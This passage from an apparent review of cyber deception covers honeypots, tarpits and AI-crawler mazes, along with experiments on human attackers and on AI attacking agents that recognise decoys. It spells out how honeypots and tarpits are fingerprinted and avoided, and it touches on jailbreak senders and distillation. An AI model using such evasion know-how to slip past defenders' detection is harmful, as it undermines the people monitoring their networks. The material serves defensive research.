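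| Decoy | Reply time | Requests per attack | Attacks in which the agent recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 s | 82.6 | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reusing answers | 2.5 s | 77.0 | 59% |
| DiffusionGemma | 0.6 s | 82.2 | 50% |
| DiffusionGemma, reusing answers | 0.2 s | 78.8 | 79% |
| Trapster with a language model | 0.5 s | 44.1 | 99% |
| Trapster with fixed rules | 0.0 s | 46.8 | 97% |

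Reusing answers sped up the faster model further, but it made both decoys easier to recognise. Gemini CLI also mistook many real applications for honeypots, so the percentages are more useful for comparing decoys than for estimating how many agents would recognise one. Trapster did badly partly because its language model received only the page address from each request.

A defender can also change a decoy's purpose by rewriting its instructions. When Vero and colleagues told the decoys to convince attackers that the application was secure, the attacking agents sent 101.9 requests on average, but they recognised the decoy in 45% of attacks, up from 24%.

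### Finding honeypots from across the internet

Honeypot developers put most of their effort into what a visitor sees after logging in, but Vetterl and Clayton showed that an attacker can often recognize a honeypot without logging in. Before any login, the two computers exchange messages to agree on matters such as encryption. The official rules for this exchange leave some details open, and different programs handle them differently. Many honeypots leave the exchange to ready-made software libraries that were not designed to behave exactly like the servers the honeypots imitate.

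To find these differences in SSH, Vetterl and Clayton combined 192 opening lines with 58,752 negotiation messages, which made about 11.3 million probes. They sent every probe to 14 programs, including real servers and several versions of two honeypots. They then turned each reply into a list of numbers and compared the lists using *cosine similarity*:

Similarity of A and B = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

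Here A · B means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products, and |A| is the square root of A · A. Identical replies score 1, and replies with nothing in common score 0. Suppose a reply can contain three features. A real server sends the first and second, so A = (1, 1, 0), and a honeypot sends the first and third, so B = (1, 0, 1). Then A · B is 1, |A| and |B| are both √2, and the similarity is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5.

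The most useful probe was the one whose replies were least alike overall. Vetterl and Clayton found one each for SSH, Telnet (an older way to control machines remotely) and HTTP (which carries web pages). They scanned about 3.3 billion internet addresses and sent the matching probe to those that responded. In a blog post, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Bitter Harvest* (2018), they reported identifying 7,605 honeypots: 2,779 for SSH, 1,166 for Telnet and 3,660 for HTTP.

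A developer can correct any one of these differences, but there are thousands. Vetterl and Clayton concluded that small patches would not be enough and that honeypots needed a new architecture. Many operators also weren't installing the existing patches. Among the SSH honeypots, 27% had gone without an update for 31 months, and only 39% included improvements from seven months earlier. Forty-four months after a weakness in Kippo, Cowrie's predecessor, became public in 2014, 546 of the 758 Kippo honeypots in the scan still had it.

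These figures are from 2018 and describe free honeypots on the open internet, so they don't show how recognisable a commercial grid inside a company is. But an intruder on an internal network can send the same probes, so a company that builds its decoys from the same free software has the same weakness.

Honeypots are also numerous enough to mislead researchers who survey the internet. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) reports about 150,000 addresses in 175 countries that appeared to host exposed industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations, water pumps and factories. It classifies about 15% of these as honeypots in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) summarises the census as showing that roughly one in five apparent devices was a honeypot or some other anomaly.

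Mladenov and colleagues inferred this from signs such as known honeypot signatures and an unusually large number of open ports. Some addresses offered industrial controls alongside Bitcoin and the remote-desktop program TeamViewer, which a real water pump would be unlikely to run together. The researchers had medium or high confidence in about two-thirds of their classifications, and counting only those gives a range of 10% to 17%. But the method works best on clumsy decoys, and a good one would pass as a real device. Attackers can also look for the same signs, so they may waste a smaller share of their attacks than the share of decoys suggests.

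### When the decoy becomes the weak point

A honeypot has to accept whatever attackers send it, so they can reach any flaw in its code. In 2025 a public security notice described one such flaw in Cowrie. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that in versions before 2.9.0, the imitated download commands sent real requests to other computers, with no limit on how many. An outsider could therefore use the honeypot to help flood someone else's site. Real downloads make a decoy more convincing but also let attackers misuse it, the same conflict between realism and safety that Honeypot Hunter exploited.

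*Rouxii* mainly tests whether AI attackers recognise decoys, but Cordeiro and colleagues also searched the code of three free honeypots for ways to attack them. They found that an outsider could disable Conpot, which imitates industrial controllers. The honeypot stopped answering until someone restarted it, but a basic check still showed its network ports as open, and its log recorded nothing unusual.

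GasPot, which imitates the fuel-tank gauges at petrol stations, let a visitor enter false data that it then showed to everyone who came later. In the test, the researchers replaced the station's name with a notice that GasPot had been detected. An attacker could warn others in the same way, and anyone studying the decoy's later conversations would have to allow for the altered data. In Cowrie, the researchers got past a filter meant to keep visitors away from internal addresses, but another error hung the visitor's session before the attack made a connection.

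Cordeiro and colleagues reported all three problems before publishing. Cowrie's developers fixed theirs in the current code, but releases up to and including 3.0.12 remain affected. The researchers contacted Conpot's maintainers, then posted their findings publicly. GasPot may never change, because it deliberately copies an old device with hardly any defences. These laboratory demonstrations don't show how often real attackers do the same.

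Conpot's failure matters most to a defender who uses decoys for detection. If a decoy reports nothing, there may be no intruder, the intruder may have recognised the decoy, or the decoy may have stopped working. A defender could detect a broken decoy by setting off its alarm on purpose, as Grafana Labs recommends for honeytokens. Checking that the machine is reachable would not be enough.

### What decoys demand of their owners

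Decoys take continual work. When a company renames its servers, moves to a new cloud provider or replaces its operating systems, the decoys have to change too, or they stand out. Someone also has to install updates, keep the decoys separate from real systems and answer alarms at night. A high-interaction honeypot needs the closest attention, because an intruder may be using it to attack others while the analysts watch.

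If an intruder uses a honeypot to attack a stranger's website, the honeypot's operator may be held legally responsible. Privacy laws may also apply to the recordings, which can contain network addresses, messages and stolen data belonging to people who never connected to the decoy. The rules differ between countries, so a company needs legal advice in each country where it records visitors.

### The British trials

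The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, set out to learn whether decoys were worth the effort. Whitehouse and Ellison write in *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0* that the programme behind this work aims to build new security services with industry and academia. In 2024 the agency invited British organisations to take part.

According to UKAuthority, it aimed to find out whether decoys help to detect intruders who are already inside a network, whether they keep detecting new ones, and whether attackers behave differently when they know that decoys are in use across the country. The plan called for at least 5,000 honeypots on the British internet, 20,000 low-interaction decoys inside organisations' networks, 200,000 more in cloud systems and two million honeytokens.

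Dimitri Chichlo, the security chief of BforeAI, doubted that organisations would see the value of taking part. He told Assured Intelligence (2024) that participants would need to be sure of some benefit. He preferred investing in technology that disrupts attacks before they reach their target.

The NCSC published its first findings in December 2025. By then the work had involved 121 organisations, 14 commercial providers and 10 product trials, in settings from cloud systems to industrial equipment, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*. The large deployment was still a plan when Infosecurity Magazine covered the findings.

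Most of the organisations thought deception could be valuable, particularly for detecting new kinds of attack and learning about attackers. But the NCSC found a lack of measures based on outcomes, such as the number of intrusions that decoys exposed or the time they saved, and said such measures were hard to produce and needed more development. The favourable verdict therefore rests mainly on the opinions of organisations that had agreed to take part, which can't show how much safer the products made them. The NCSC also warned that decoys can produce noise instead of insight without good data and a clear strategy.

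One finding was that providers used the same terms to mean different things, so customers struggled to understand what they were buying. The NCSC now plans to standardise its own vocabulary. Another finding was that organisations wanted impartial advice, real case studies and reassurance that the tools were safe and effective. Without these, beginners found it hard to choose among the many providers.

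The fourth finding was that badly configured decoys may miss attacks and give their owners a false sense of security, and can even create new ways into a network. The NCSC said decoys need regular updates and adjustment as the network around them changes. The many neglected honeypots in Vetterl and Clayton's scan suggest that this concern is realistic.

The last finding was that 90% of organisations preferred secrecy. The NCSC thinks they may be missing an opportunity, because some research suggests that attackers become less confident when they believe decoys are present. A national programme might combine secrecy with deterrence if the government announced that British networks contain thousands of decoys without saying who has them. The December findings did not settle the NCSC's third question, which is whether attackers would then change their behaviour.

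In *Beyond Guesswork*, Kahlhofer and Krieger (2026), who both work at the software company Dynatrace, describe the basic methods for measuring how well deception works as still underdeveloped. Research on why so few organisations use decoys is also thin. SANS Institute's *Breaking Through Deception* (2025) combined laboratory tests with a survey of just 20 security professionals.

Customers therefore have to judge vendors' claims largely for themselves. This became harder in one respect when Proofpoint bought Illusive and SentinelOne bought Attivo, because a company that buys decoys as part of a larger security package can't easily tell which part stopped an attack.

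## Experiments with human attackers

The NCSC found few outcome measures in the field, but laboratory experiments provide some. These experiments give good evidence that decoys detect and mislead skilled people. The evidence that decoys keep attackers away is much weaker.

### Cohen's student teams

Fred Cohen, who wrote the Deception ToolKit, ran one of the earliest comparisons of attacks with and without deception around 2001. Five teams of computing students attacked small networks in four-hour sessions, 30 runs in all, with deception switched on for some teams and off for others. Observers noted when each team reached each step towards the real target, and recorded steps down false paths separately.

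Teams facing deception made less progress towards the real target. In the first exercise, the machine that was easy to find was a decoy, and the real target was hidden. The deceived teams broke into the decoy, believed they had won and stopped working.

After three weeks, Cohen's group explained the deceptions to every team and gave them the source code. The teams then attacked a single, more complex network in up to three sessions. Both teams without deception reached the fourth step within three hours. Of the three teams facing deception, one took 11 hours to get that far and the other two quit. The students knew how the deceptions worked but still had not learned to tell them from the real systems.

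Five teams are too few for firm conclusions, and the participants were students rather than professional intruders. The observers also knew whether the deception was on, and they sometimes laughed while sitting in the same room as the teams.

### Three professionals, four exercises

The next important study, *Friend or Faux* (Ferguson-Walter, LaFon and Shade, 2017), used professionals. It reported pilot studies by researchers at the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence agency. These were the four exercises with a three-person team mentioned earlier, held about six months apart. The attackers thought aloud as they worked.

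In the first exercise, the three attackers did not know about the decoys. Ferguson-Walter reports that decoys made up 19% of the machines but drew 83% of the team's exploits (attacks that use a particular flaw). When these failed, the attackers blamed their typing or their tools.

The researchers then told the team that the network contained decoys. The team still couldn't identify them, but it stopped attacking Windows XP machines, which had looked the most vulnerable, and turned to Windows 7. The network had both real and decoy machines running each system, so the warning gave the real XP machines some protection.

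For the third exercise, the researchers removed the decoys but told the attackers that decoys were present. The attackers spent a long time looking for them, confidently labelled some real machines as decoys and never concluded that there were none. Before the last exercise, the attackers received the decoy product's user guide and marketing material. They avoided detection, but only by reverting to slower, older methods.

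The team's learning from earlier exercises is a particular problem for the third. Real decoys had already fooled them on that network, and that experience may have persuaded them more than the false warning did.

### The Tularosa study

The Tularosa study involved more than 130 professional red-teamers, who attack their clients' networks to find weaknesses. They had worked in cybersecurity for about eight years on average. The main analysis, *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021), covers 123 of them.

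Each participant spent a day working alone on an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. Two of the four groups also had 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly like real machines but resisted every attack. One group with decoys and one without read an extra sentence warning that the network might contain deception. All participants played spies who already had a foothold and wanted to gather information without spoiling later operations.

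The researchers set no specific target, so they had to judge progress from keystrokes, network traffic, screen recordings and the participants' own reports. Several measures concern EternalBlue, a well-known exploit for Windows file sharing that worked on some of the real machines. The table compares the two groups without decoys with the two that had them:

| Average per participant | Without decoys | With decoys | Difference | p |
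|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands naming a real machine | 32.0 | 22.8 | −29% | below 0.01 |
| Data sent to real machines | 0.321 GB | 0.241 GB | −25% | 0.022 |
| Times EternalBlue was loaded | 17.3 | 4.6 | −73% | 0.046 |
| EternalBlue attempts detected on real machines | 3.89 | 1.88 | −52% | 0.014 |
| Valuable files taken | 3.86 | 1.52 | −61% | 0.055 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if decoys had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, and the p-value for stolen files is just above that. The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, which would compare each difference with the normal variation between people.

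Some of these results could be due to chance. The researchers tested many measures and left out comparisons that were not significant, and several of the published p-values are close to 0.05. The p-value of 0.0034 for attempts to use a stolen administrator account also looks like a misprint, because the published test statistic corresponds to about 0.034. Still, the measures come from different kinds of record and nearly all point the same way, which would be unlikely if decoys made no difference.

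The decoys made up half the machines and drew 52% of the commands that contained a machine's address, only slightly more than their share. They seem to have protected the real machines mainly by giving attackers more places to waste effort. But in the pilot, decoys drew more than four times their share of exploits, so a smaller number of tempting decoys might work just as well.

The decoys were most clearly successful at detecting attackers. Every participant on a network with decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. But anyone who scanned the whole network would have touched all 50 decoys, and with only a day, participants had little reason to be patient. A slower intruder on a network with fewer decoys would have a better chance of avoiding them.

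### Decoys with a warning

The group that had both decoys and a warning made the least progress:

| Group | People | Average EternalBlue attempts on real machines | Average successful exploits reported | People who took valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 | 9 (26%) |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 | 4 (14%) |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 | 4 (13%) |
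| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 | 2 (7%) |

This surprised many people who had assumed that decoys work only while they are secret. However, the comparison with the control group is stronger than the comparison between the two groups with decoys. For EternalBlue attempts, the significant difference Ferguson-Walter and colleagues report is between the warned group with decoys and the control group, so the table doesn't show how much the warning added to the effect of the decoys.

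In the two groups that faced decoys, warned participants chose an average of 3.42 decoys as targets in Metasploit, a popular attack program, compared with 1.7 for those without a warning. Warned participants also set off their first decoy alarm sooner, after about 12 minutes rather than 21. The researchers think many of them went looking for the deception, and one participant admitted wasting a lot of time on the search.

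Only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those who had no warning. The researchers believe this is because the warned participants had made less progress and so reached the login stage less often, rather than because the warning had helped them recognise and avoid decoys. Two other results support this explanation. Warned participants targeted more decoys, and they misidentified 45% more machines, for example by taking a decoy for a real machine or the reverse.

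Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," the participant wrote.

### A warning without decoys

The warning had no statistically significant effect on people whose network contained no decoys. They reported fewer successful exploits than the control group, but made almost the same number of EternalBlue attempts. But some blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there. One wrote that the network "was filled with deception" and described spending most of the day on false trails.

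Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that their simulated network was too tidy. A real network is full of mistakes, odd settings and broken machines that a suspicious intruder could take for traps, as the three professionals in the pilot did. The idea is plausible, but nobody has tested it with a proper comparison.

The wording of the warning may also have been too weak. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) asked participants afterwards how strongly they believed there had been deception, and scored their answers from 1 to 5. The average was clearly higher with decoys (3.60) than without (2.19). It was also higher with the warning (3.21) than without (2.58), but that difference was not significant. Participants were warned only that there might be deception, and many may not have believed it.

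Cohen's exercises gave a similar result. Once the students knew about deception, the two teams that faced none sometimes thought they had found some and wasted time on it, but they soon recovered.

### Other experiments

*The Moonraker Study*, a later experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, tested deception inside the machines themselves. Software intercepted certain commands and returned false answers while participants tried to steal data from a virtual network. Fewer people completed the theft when the deception was on, and they reported more confusion and surprise. Those who finished despite the deception took longer than those who finished without it. The true delay may be greater than this difference, because the participants most hindered by the deception probably never finished.

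*Decoys in Cybersecurity* (Aggarwal, Du and colleagues, 2021) examined how disguising machines affects attackers. 48 people who had passed a cybersecurity quiz had an hour to steal files from a simulated network of 20 real machines and 20 honeypots. They earned points for stealing from real machines and lost points for stealing from honeypots. Some faced honeypots with typical giveaways, such as an outdated operating system. Others faced honeypots disguised as real machines, or a network where the real machines were also made to look like honeypots.

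Both kinds of disguise led participants to attack honeypots more often and take more data from them. Disguising the real machines as well brought no further benefit. The typical participant in every group broke into 12 or 13 machines, so the disguises diverted attackers without slowing them down. The comparison between the two disguises was not entirely fair, because the simulation also raised the success rate of attacks on the disguised real machines from 40% to 80%.

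Experiments like these are expensive because they require building a network and paying experts to attack it. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer and colleagues, 2024) uses a cheaper questionnaire in which people look at pieces of a web application and mark what they would attack. The 47 participants were 35 professionals and 12 hacking competition players. The material contained 19 real weaknesses and 25 kinds of trap.

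Participants fell for traps about 37% of the time, and deception reduced their chance of finding a real weakness by about 22% on average. A questionnaire can compare many traps quickly, before anyone builds them, but it can't show what happens after a mistake. On a real system, a person who attacks a trap might notice the error seconds later, then go back and find the weakness. The 22% therefore measures attention, and may not mean 22% fewer successful attacks.

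### Do decoys keep attackers away?

The argument for deterrence is that attackers who keep wasting effort will give up, and that others will stay away once they expect the same treatment. The Tularosa study supports the idea that decoys waste attackers' effort. It couldn't test whether attackers would then give up or stay away, because its participants worked for a fixed day and had only one network to attack. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers often decide how long to continue based on their interest, the difficulty and their other priorities.

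The participants' behavior doesn't settle the matter either. Those who were warned about deception hurried to find it instead of staying away, which is good for detection. Those who met decoys without a warning often kept repeating attacks that could never work. Their screens showed 3,015 EternalBlue failure messages, against about 1,100 in each of the other groups, although the difference was not statistically significant. Confusion can therefore make people persist, particularly if they blame themselves.

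The frustration may not last long. On the study's second day, participants attacked a similar network under different conditions. Ferguson-Walter (2020) found in *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* that people who had faced decoys or a warning on the first day reported less frustration on the second, when they faced neither.

Real attackers have more to lose than the participants did. Nobody was defending the Tularosa network, and getting caught had no consequences. A criminal or a spy might react more cautiously to a warning. But over half the participants said their usual jobs last a week or more, and an attacker with that much time might work out which machines are fake.

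Cohen's students, unlike the red-teamers, could leave. By the last session, 3 of the 15 people who had started the final exercise with deception were still taking part, compared with 8 of the 12 who had started without it. This is the best laboratory evidence that deception makes people give up. But the students mostly left as teams, so their decisions weren't independent, and they also said they preferred to spend the time on other projects. Quitting was easier for them than it would be for a spy ordered to get into a particular company, who can't easily choose another target. They also gave up after hours of attacking, so the result doesn't show that deception would keep people from starting an attack.

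There is little field evidence. The most direct comes from the Naval Postgraduate School. *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* (Rowe, Custy and Duong, 2007) proposed making ordinary computers look like honeypots. The researchers reasoned that attackers avoid honeypots because honeypots expose their methods and are hard to use for attacking others. A related paper, *Fake Honeypots* (Rowe, Duong and Custy), describes an experiment in which they exposed a honeypot to real attackers and made it increasingly obvious that it was a honeypot. They reported that attacks on it decreased.

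A decline in attacks on a honeypot may mean that attackers are avoiding it, as spammers avoided decoys with the program Honeypot Hunter. But a decline on one honeypot is weak evidence, because attack traffic on the internet rises and falls for many reasons. Most of the attackers who reach such a machine are also looking for any easy target and lose nothing by moving on. Frederick, Rowe and Wong also tried deceptive tactics on live internet traffic, which shows how strangers respond to a honeypot but not whether a determined intruder would give up on an organisation.

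These experiments support the claims that decoys help defenders detect attackers and reduce the progress attackers make. It is reasonable to hope that decoys also deter attacks, but none of the studies compares organisations known to use decoys with organisations that are not.

### Should defenders announce their decoys?

Most organisations in the NCSC's trials preferred to keep their use of deception secret, and researchers disagree about whether they are right. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues describe the two positions. A 2018 survey by Daniel Fraunholz and others concluded that deception works significantly better when attackers don't know about it. Jim Yuill and his co-authors argued in 2006 that attackers who know about it begin to mistake harmless oddities for traps.

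The Tularosa results favour Yuill's side, at least for a true and vague warning. But the participants read the warning in their instructions from the researchers, who had no obvious reason to mislead them. A real attacker would hear it from the defender, who would want to scare attackers off whether or not there were any decoys. If many organisations claimed to have decoys when they had none, attackers would have good reason to ignore the warning.

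An announcement could also attract people who enjoy a challenge, or prompt careful attackers to prepare. The warned red-teamers set off alarms sooner, so a defender who only wants an early alarm has less reason to keep quiet than one who wants to study intruders for weeks.

How much detail attackers know about the deception also matters. The three professionals who read the product's user guide avoided detection but had to work slowly. The people who had designed Cohen's experiments had a similar result when they attacked one of his networks themselves. They avoided every deception and left few traces, but they didn't get as far as the students who faced no deception, though their session was also one hour shorter. In both cases, attackers with detailed knowledge were somewhat delayed but raised no alarm, which is a poor result for a defender who relies on decoys for detection. Ferguson-Walter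 and colleagues likewise expect decoys to work less well if attackers learn which product a defender uses, where the decoys are and how each one is set up.

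## Tarpits: making the attacker wait

Decoys slowed down even the attackers who knew how they worked, but that delay was a by-product. Defenders install tarpits specifically to slow attackers down.

### How LaBrea holds a connection

In 2001 the Code Red worm was scanning the internet for Windows web servers to infect. Liston used only 20% to 30% of the addresses on his network, and realised that anything contacting the unused ones was almost certainly hostile. He wrote LaBrea to reply from those addresses.

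*Uncovering Network Tarpits with Degreaser* (Alt, Beverly and Dainotti, 2014) describes packet by packet how LaBrea works. When the worm tries an unused address, the local router sends a request to find which machine on the network has it. No machine replies, so the router repeats the request about once a second. After the fourth request, LaBrea replies with the hardware address of a network card that doesn't exist. The router then delivers the worm's message and LaBrea accepts the connection.

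The next step exploits TCP, the protocol that carries most internet connections. Each side sends the other the number of bytes it is ready to receive, called the *window*. LaBrea starts with a window of 10 bytes and then reduces it to zero. The worm's computer has to wait and check from time to time whether the window has reopened, but it never does. If the computer tries to close the connection normally, LaBrea ignores the request, so the computer has to keep the connection in memory until another timer runs out. In a simpler mode, LaBrea accepts the connection and ignores everything after that. It keeps no record of the connection in either mode, so holding one uses almost no resources.

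Before LaBrea existed, Mihnea Stoenescu read Liston's proposal and tried the idea with one computer answering for a whole block of addresses. Six infected machines connected each minute, and he estimated that together they lost 15 minutes of attack time. Liston reported in his announcement of LaBrea, forwarded to the NANOG mailing list, that he had held 54 connections for an average of 1 minute 41 seconds each. He expected a scanner running on Linux to stay for 24 minutes, because Linux waited longer than Windows before giving up.

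In a reply titled *Re: LaBrea tarpit info and URL*, Greenwell (2001) objected that attackers could simply add their own timeout.

### What a timeout does to the delay

Suppose a scanner tries 100,000 addresses using 100 threads, each handling one address at a time. If each address takes 1 second, the scan takes 100,000 / 100 = 1,000 seconds.

Now suppose 1,000 of the addresses are tarpits. Without a timeout, each thread hangs permanently on the first tarpit it reaches, which on average is its hundredth address. All the threads are stuck after roughly 100 × 100 = 10,000 addresses, and the scanner never reaches the other 90%.

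With a timeout, a thread loses a fixed time at each tarpit and moves on. If the threads share the work evenly:

Scan time = (99,000 × 1 + 1,000 × timeout) / number of threads

A 30-second timeout gives (99,000 + 30,000) / 100 = 1,290 seconds, so 1,000 tarpits have made the scan only 29% longer. The attacker can reduce the delay further with a shorter timeout or more threads:

| Timeout | 100 threads | 1,000 threads |
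|---|---|---|
| No tarpits on the network | 1,000 s | 100 s |
| 3 seconds | 1,020 s | 102 s |
| 30 seconds | 1,290 s | 129 s |
| 5 minutes | 3,990 s | 399 s |
| None | Stuck after about 10,000 addresses | Stuck after nearly all 100,000 |

The defender can respond by adding more tarpits. With 10,000 of them, the scan using 100 threads and a 30-second timeout would take 3,900 seconds. But an attacker with enough threads can still finish quickly.

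The 290 seconds gained in the first example are useful only if the defender acts in that time, such as by blocking the scanner before it finishes. An analyst who reads the log the next morning gains nothing from the delay. Worms are a partial exception, because a worm stuck in one network has less time to attack others, even if nobody reads the log.

### How long clients stay

Mail servers provide a good record of attackers learning to abandon tarpits. The OpenBSD operating system includes spamd, a program that replies to known spammers at one character per second, so the whole exchange takes about 400 seconds. In a sample of about 110,000 connections over 36 hours, many spammers stayed to the end, but many others disconnected within a few seconds. Such early disconnections had been less common in the program's first year or so. A contributor to a FreeBSD mailing list recalled that spammers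 eventually gave up after 3 seconds.

The developers used this impatience by making spamd answer unknown senders slowly for the first 10 seconds and then at full speed. Legitimate mail servers waited, but many spammers left without delivering anything, so the tarpit no longer needed to hold anyone for long.

*Endlessh* (Wellons, 2019) is a tarpit for SSH, the remote-login service. SSH allows a server to send any number of lines before it states its version, so Endlessh sends a random line every 10 seconds and never states its version. Wellons once had 1,378 clients trapped at once. Each needed only 78 bytes of the program's memory, plus what the operating system uses for a connection.

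However, most clients don't stay long. *Tarpit effects on ssh scanner behavior circa 2020* analyses 121,220 connections to a home server running Endlessh. The average connection lasted 119 seconds, but the median was only 17 seconds, and many clients seemed to have a 15-second timeout. One stayed for almost eight days. Another opened a new connection about every 30 seconds for over three hours without closing any. The tarpit held about 400 of its connections at the peak but didn't stop it from opening new ones at the same rate.

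Long connections are therefore weak evidence of delay. *StallGrid* (Cordeiro, Andersen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports the same problem with tarpits for industrial control systems. Three of its five tarpits used Modbus, a protocol in which a device can reply that it is still working on a request or too busy to answer. These three gave such replies to every request. Over several weeks, all five accumulated more than 2,000 hours of open connections, but the median connection lasted 10 to 12 seconds. Many of the longest lasted about as long as an operating system normally keeps an idle connection before checking on it, so the scanners may have stopped using them without closing them.

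Tarpits that waited 1.5 seconds before each reply held clients for longer in total than those that waited 3 seconds. For Modbus the difference was at least 75%. This is probably because common scanning tools give up on a request after about 2 seconds, so a tarpit has to answer just before then to keep them connected. But each tarpit had its own internet address, and the researchers didn't swap the delays between addresses, so some of the difference may come from which scanners visited each one.

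Attackers can also detect and avoid tarpits. Alt and colleagues built Degreaser, which recognises tarpits from two to six packets, mainly by their unusually small TCP windows and missing TCP options. It found more than 215,000 fake addresses on the internet. A scanner with such a test hardly needs a timeout, because it can skip a tarpit almost immediately.

### Occupying all of a worm's connections

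The best evidence that a tarpit can delay real attacks comes from an experiment on Mirai, malware that takes over home routers and other internet-connected devices. An infected device sends thousands of probes a second without waiting for replies. When a reply arrives, the device opens a connection to the sender and starts guessing passwords. It can have up to 128 of these connections open at once, so an ordinary tarpit that occupies only one makes little difference.

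Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, describes a tarpit that occupied, on average, 126 of the 128 connections of a device infected with Mirai. Mirai keeps no list of the addresses it has probed, so it accepts a reply to a probe it never sent. The tarpit sent each infected device 100 forged replies a second, and the device kept connecting back to guess passwords. Tests on four routers showed no loss of speed for their owners.

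The tarpit ran for 35 days in 2021 and trapped just under half of the infected devices on an average day. Most of the others were behind equipment that blocked the forged replies, and they served as a comparison group. Untrapped devices attacked 84% of the potential victims they found, compared with 17% for trapped ones. Worldwide, the average time before Mirai reinfected a device rose 21%, from 12.1 to 14.6 hours.

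The two groups were on different kinds of network, so the comparison isn't perfect. But when Griffioen stopped the tarpit, password guessing by long-infected devices doubled almost immediately, which makes another explanation unlikely. The related paper, *Could you clean up the Internet with a Pit of Tar?*, concludes that a few thousand tarpits could contain this type of malware. That would depend on Mirai's authors leaving the flaw in place.

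### Endless websites for AI crawlers

Tarpits became popular again in 2025, when website owners began using them against crawlers, the programs that collect web pages to train AI models. Many owners felt that crawlers were ignoring *robots.txt*, a file in which a site lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested this on a group of websites and found that crawlers complied less with stricter rules. On a scale from 0 to 1, compliance among AI search crawlers was about 0.90 when they were asked to wait 30 seconds between pages and 0.35 when they were told to stay away. A crawler that visits rarely would comply with the 30-second wait even if it never read the file.

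Nepenthes, released in January 2025, generates pages whose links lead only to more such pages. The pages are random, but a given address always produces the same one, so the site looks like a collection of ordinary files, according to OSNews' *Nepenthes a dangerous tarpit to trap LLM crawlers*. The program sends the pages slowly and can fill them with nonsense text in the hope of spoiling AI training data. Its author started the project after Facebook's crawler made more than 30 million requests to his site, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*.

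Iocaine, by Gergely Nagy, applies the same idea but doesn't try to slow crawlers down. The website's front-end server decides which visitors are crawlers and sends them to iocaine, which serves them nonsense, while everyone else gets the real site. Nagy described it on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) as a maze that ordinary visitors never see.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, launched a tarpit that its customers can switch on with one click. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) says that blocking crawlers prompts their operators to change tactics. AI Labyrinth instead gives suspected crawlers hidden links to pages that an AI model wrote in advance. The pages contain real scientific facts, to avoid spreading misinformation. Cloudflare also uses the maze to detect bots, because a visitor who follows four links into it is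 very unlikely to be human. The announcement doesn't report how much time crawlers lose or how often the system misjudges a visitor.

Operators who did publish measurements saw very different results. Nagy told Ars Technica that iocaine cut bot traffic to his site by about 94%. An operator quoted in chmaynard's *How a Nonsense Maze Trap Revealed LLM Training Scrapers* found that the maze received 99.9% of all requests while the total stayed the same. The maze diverted the crawlers to pages that took little computation to produce, but didn't drive them away.

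The largest experiment used no delay. For *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) built a website with tens of billions of possible pages for a fictitious company and answered every request as fast as he could. The site served a billion requests in five months, almost all for different pages. Silvers attributes 248 million of the requests to Alibaba's Qwen and 151 million to OpenAI's GPTBot. The Qwen crawler's requests were disguised as Chrome visits from a Google search, so a site that relied on crawlers to identify themselves would have missed it.

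Crawlers can escape a maze by limiting how many pages they take from one site, which works much like a scanner's timeout. Silvers noticed that some crawlers took more pages when he spread them over subdomains such as archives-1991.acpwb.com. He suspects that they treat each subdomain as a separate website with its own limit.

A billion wasted requests may not have delayed the crawlers' other work, because a large crawler visits many sites in parallel. The experiments did not measure whether the crawlers collected fewer real pages elsewhere. An AI agent that reads pages through a language model may be more vulnerable, since every page also uses tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

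Mazes also put more load on their owners' servers than LaBrea or Endlessh do. Silvers' site reached about 1,500 requests a second, and the Qwen crawler overwhelmed the server at one point. Nepenthes can keep a processor constantly busy. Cloudflare avoids some of this load by writing its pages in advance, but it still has to send them.

Tarpits also catch legitimate crawlers. Nepenthes can't distinguish a search engine's crawler from one collecting training data, so a site that uses it may disappear from search results. Google's mobile crawler made 5.5 million requests to Silvers' site. YunoHost, a project that packages Nepenthes for home servers, tells owners to list the maze in robots.txt so that it catches only crawlers that ignore the file. Cloudflare exempts crawlers whose identity it has verified and marks its decoy pages so that search engines won't list them.

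Older tarpits have the same problem. Alt and colleagues found that a census of internet addresses had counted networks full of tarpits as fully occupied. In *StallGrid*, scanners that a threat-intelligence company classed as benign made 28% to 39% of the connections but accounted for at most 12% of the time.

### Slowing down suspicious accounts

An AI provider could apply the same idea by answering suspicious accounts more slowly. These accounts might belong to people sending one jailbreak after another, or to a competitor collecting answers for distillation.

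Suppose the competitor wants a million answers and has 100 accounts, each allowed one request at a time. If an answer takes 5 seconds, the job takes 1,000,000 × 5 / 100 = 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. Adding 10 seconds to each answer extends it to about 42 hours, but the competitor can get back to 14 hours by opening another 200 accounts. The delay therefore works mainly by making the competitor acquire more accounts, so its effect depends on how hard the provider makes it to open them. It would do little to slow someone typing jailbreaks by hand, since a conversation of 20 messages would take just over three minutes longer.

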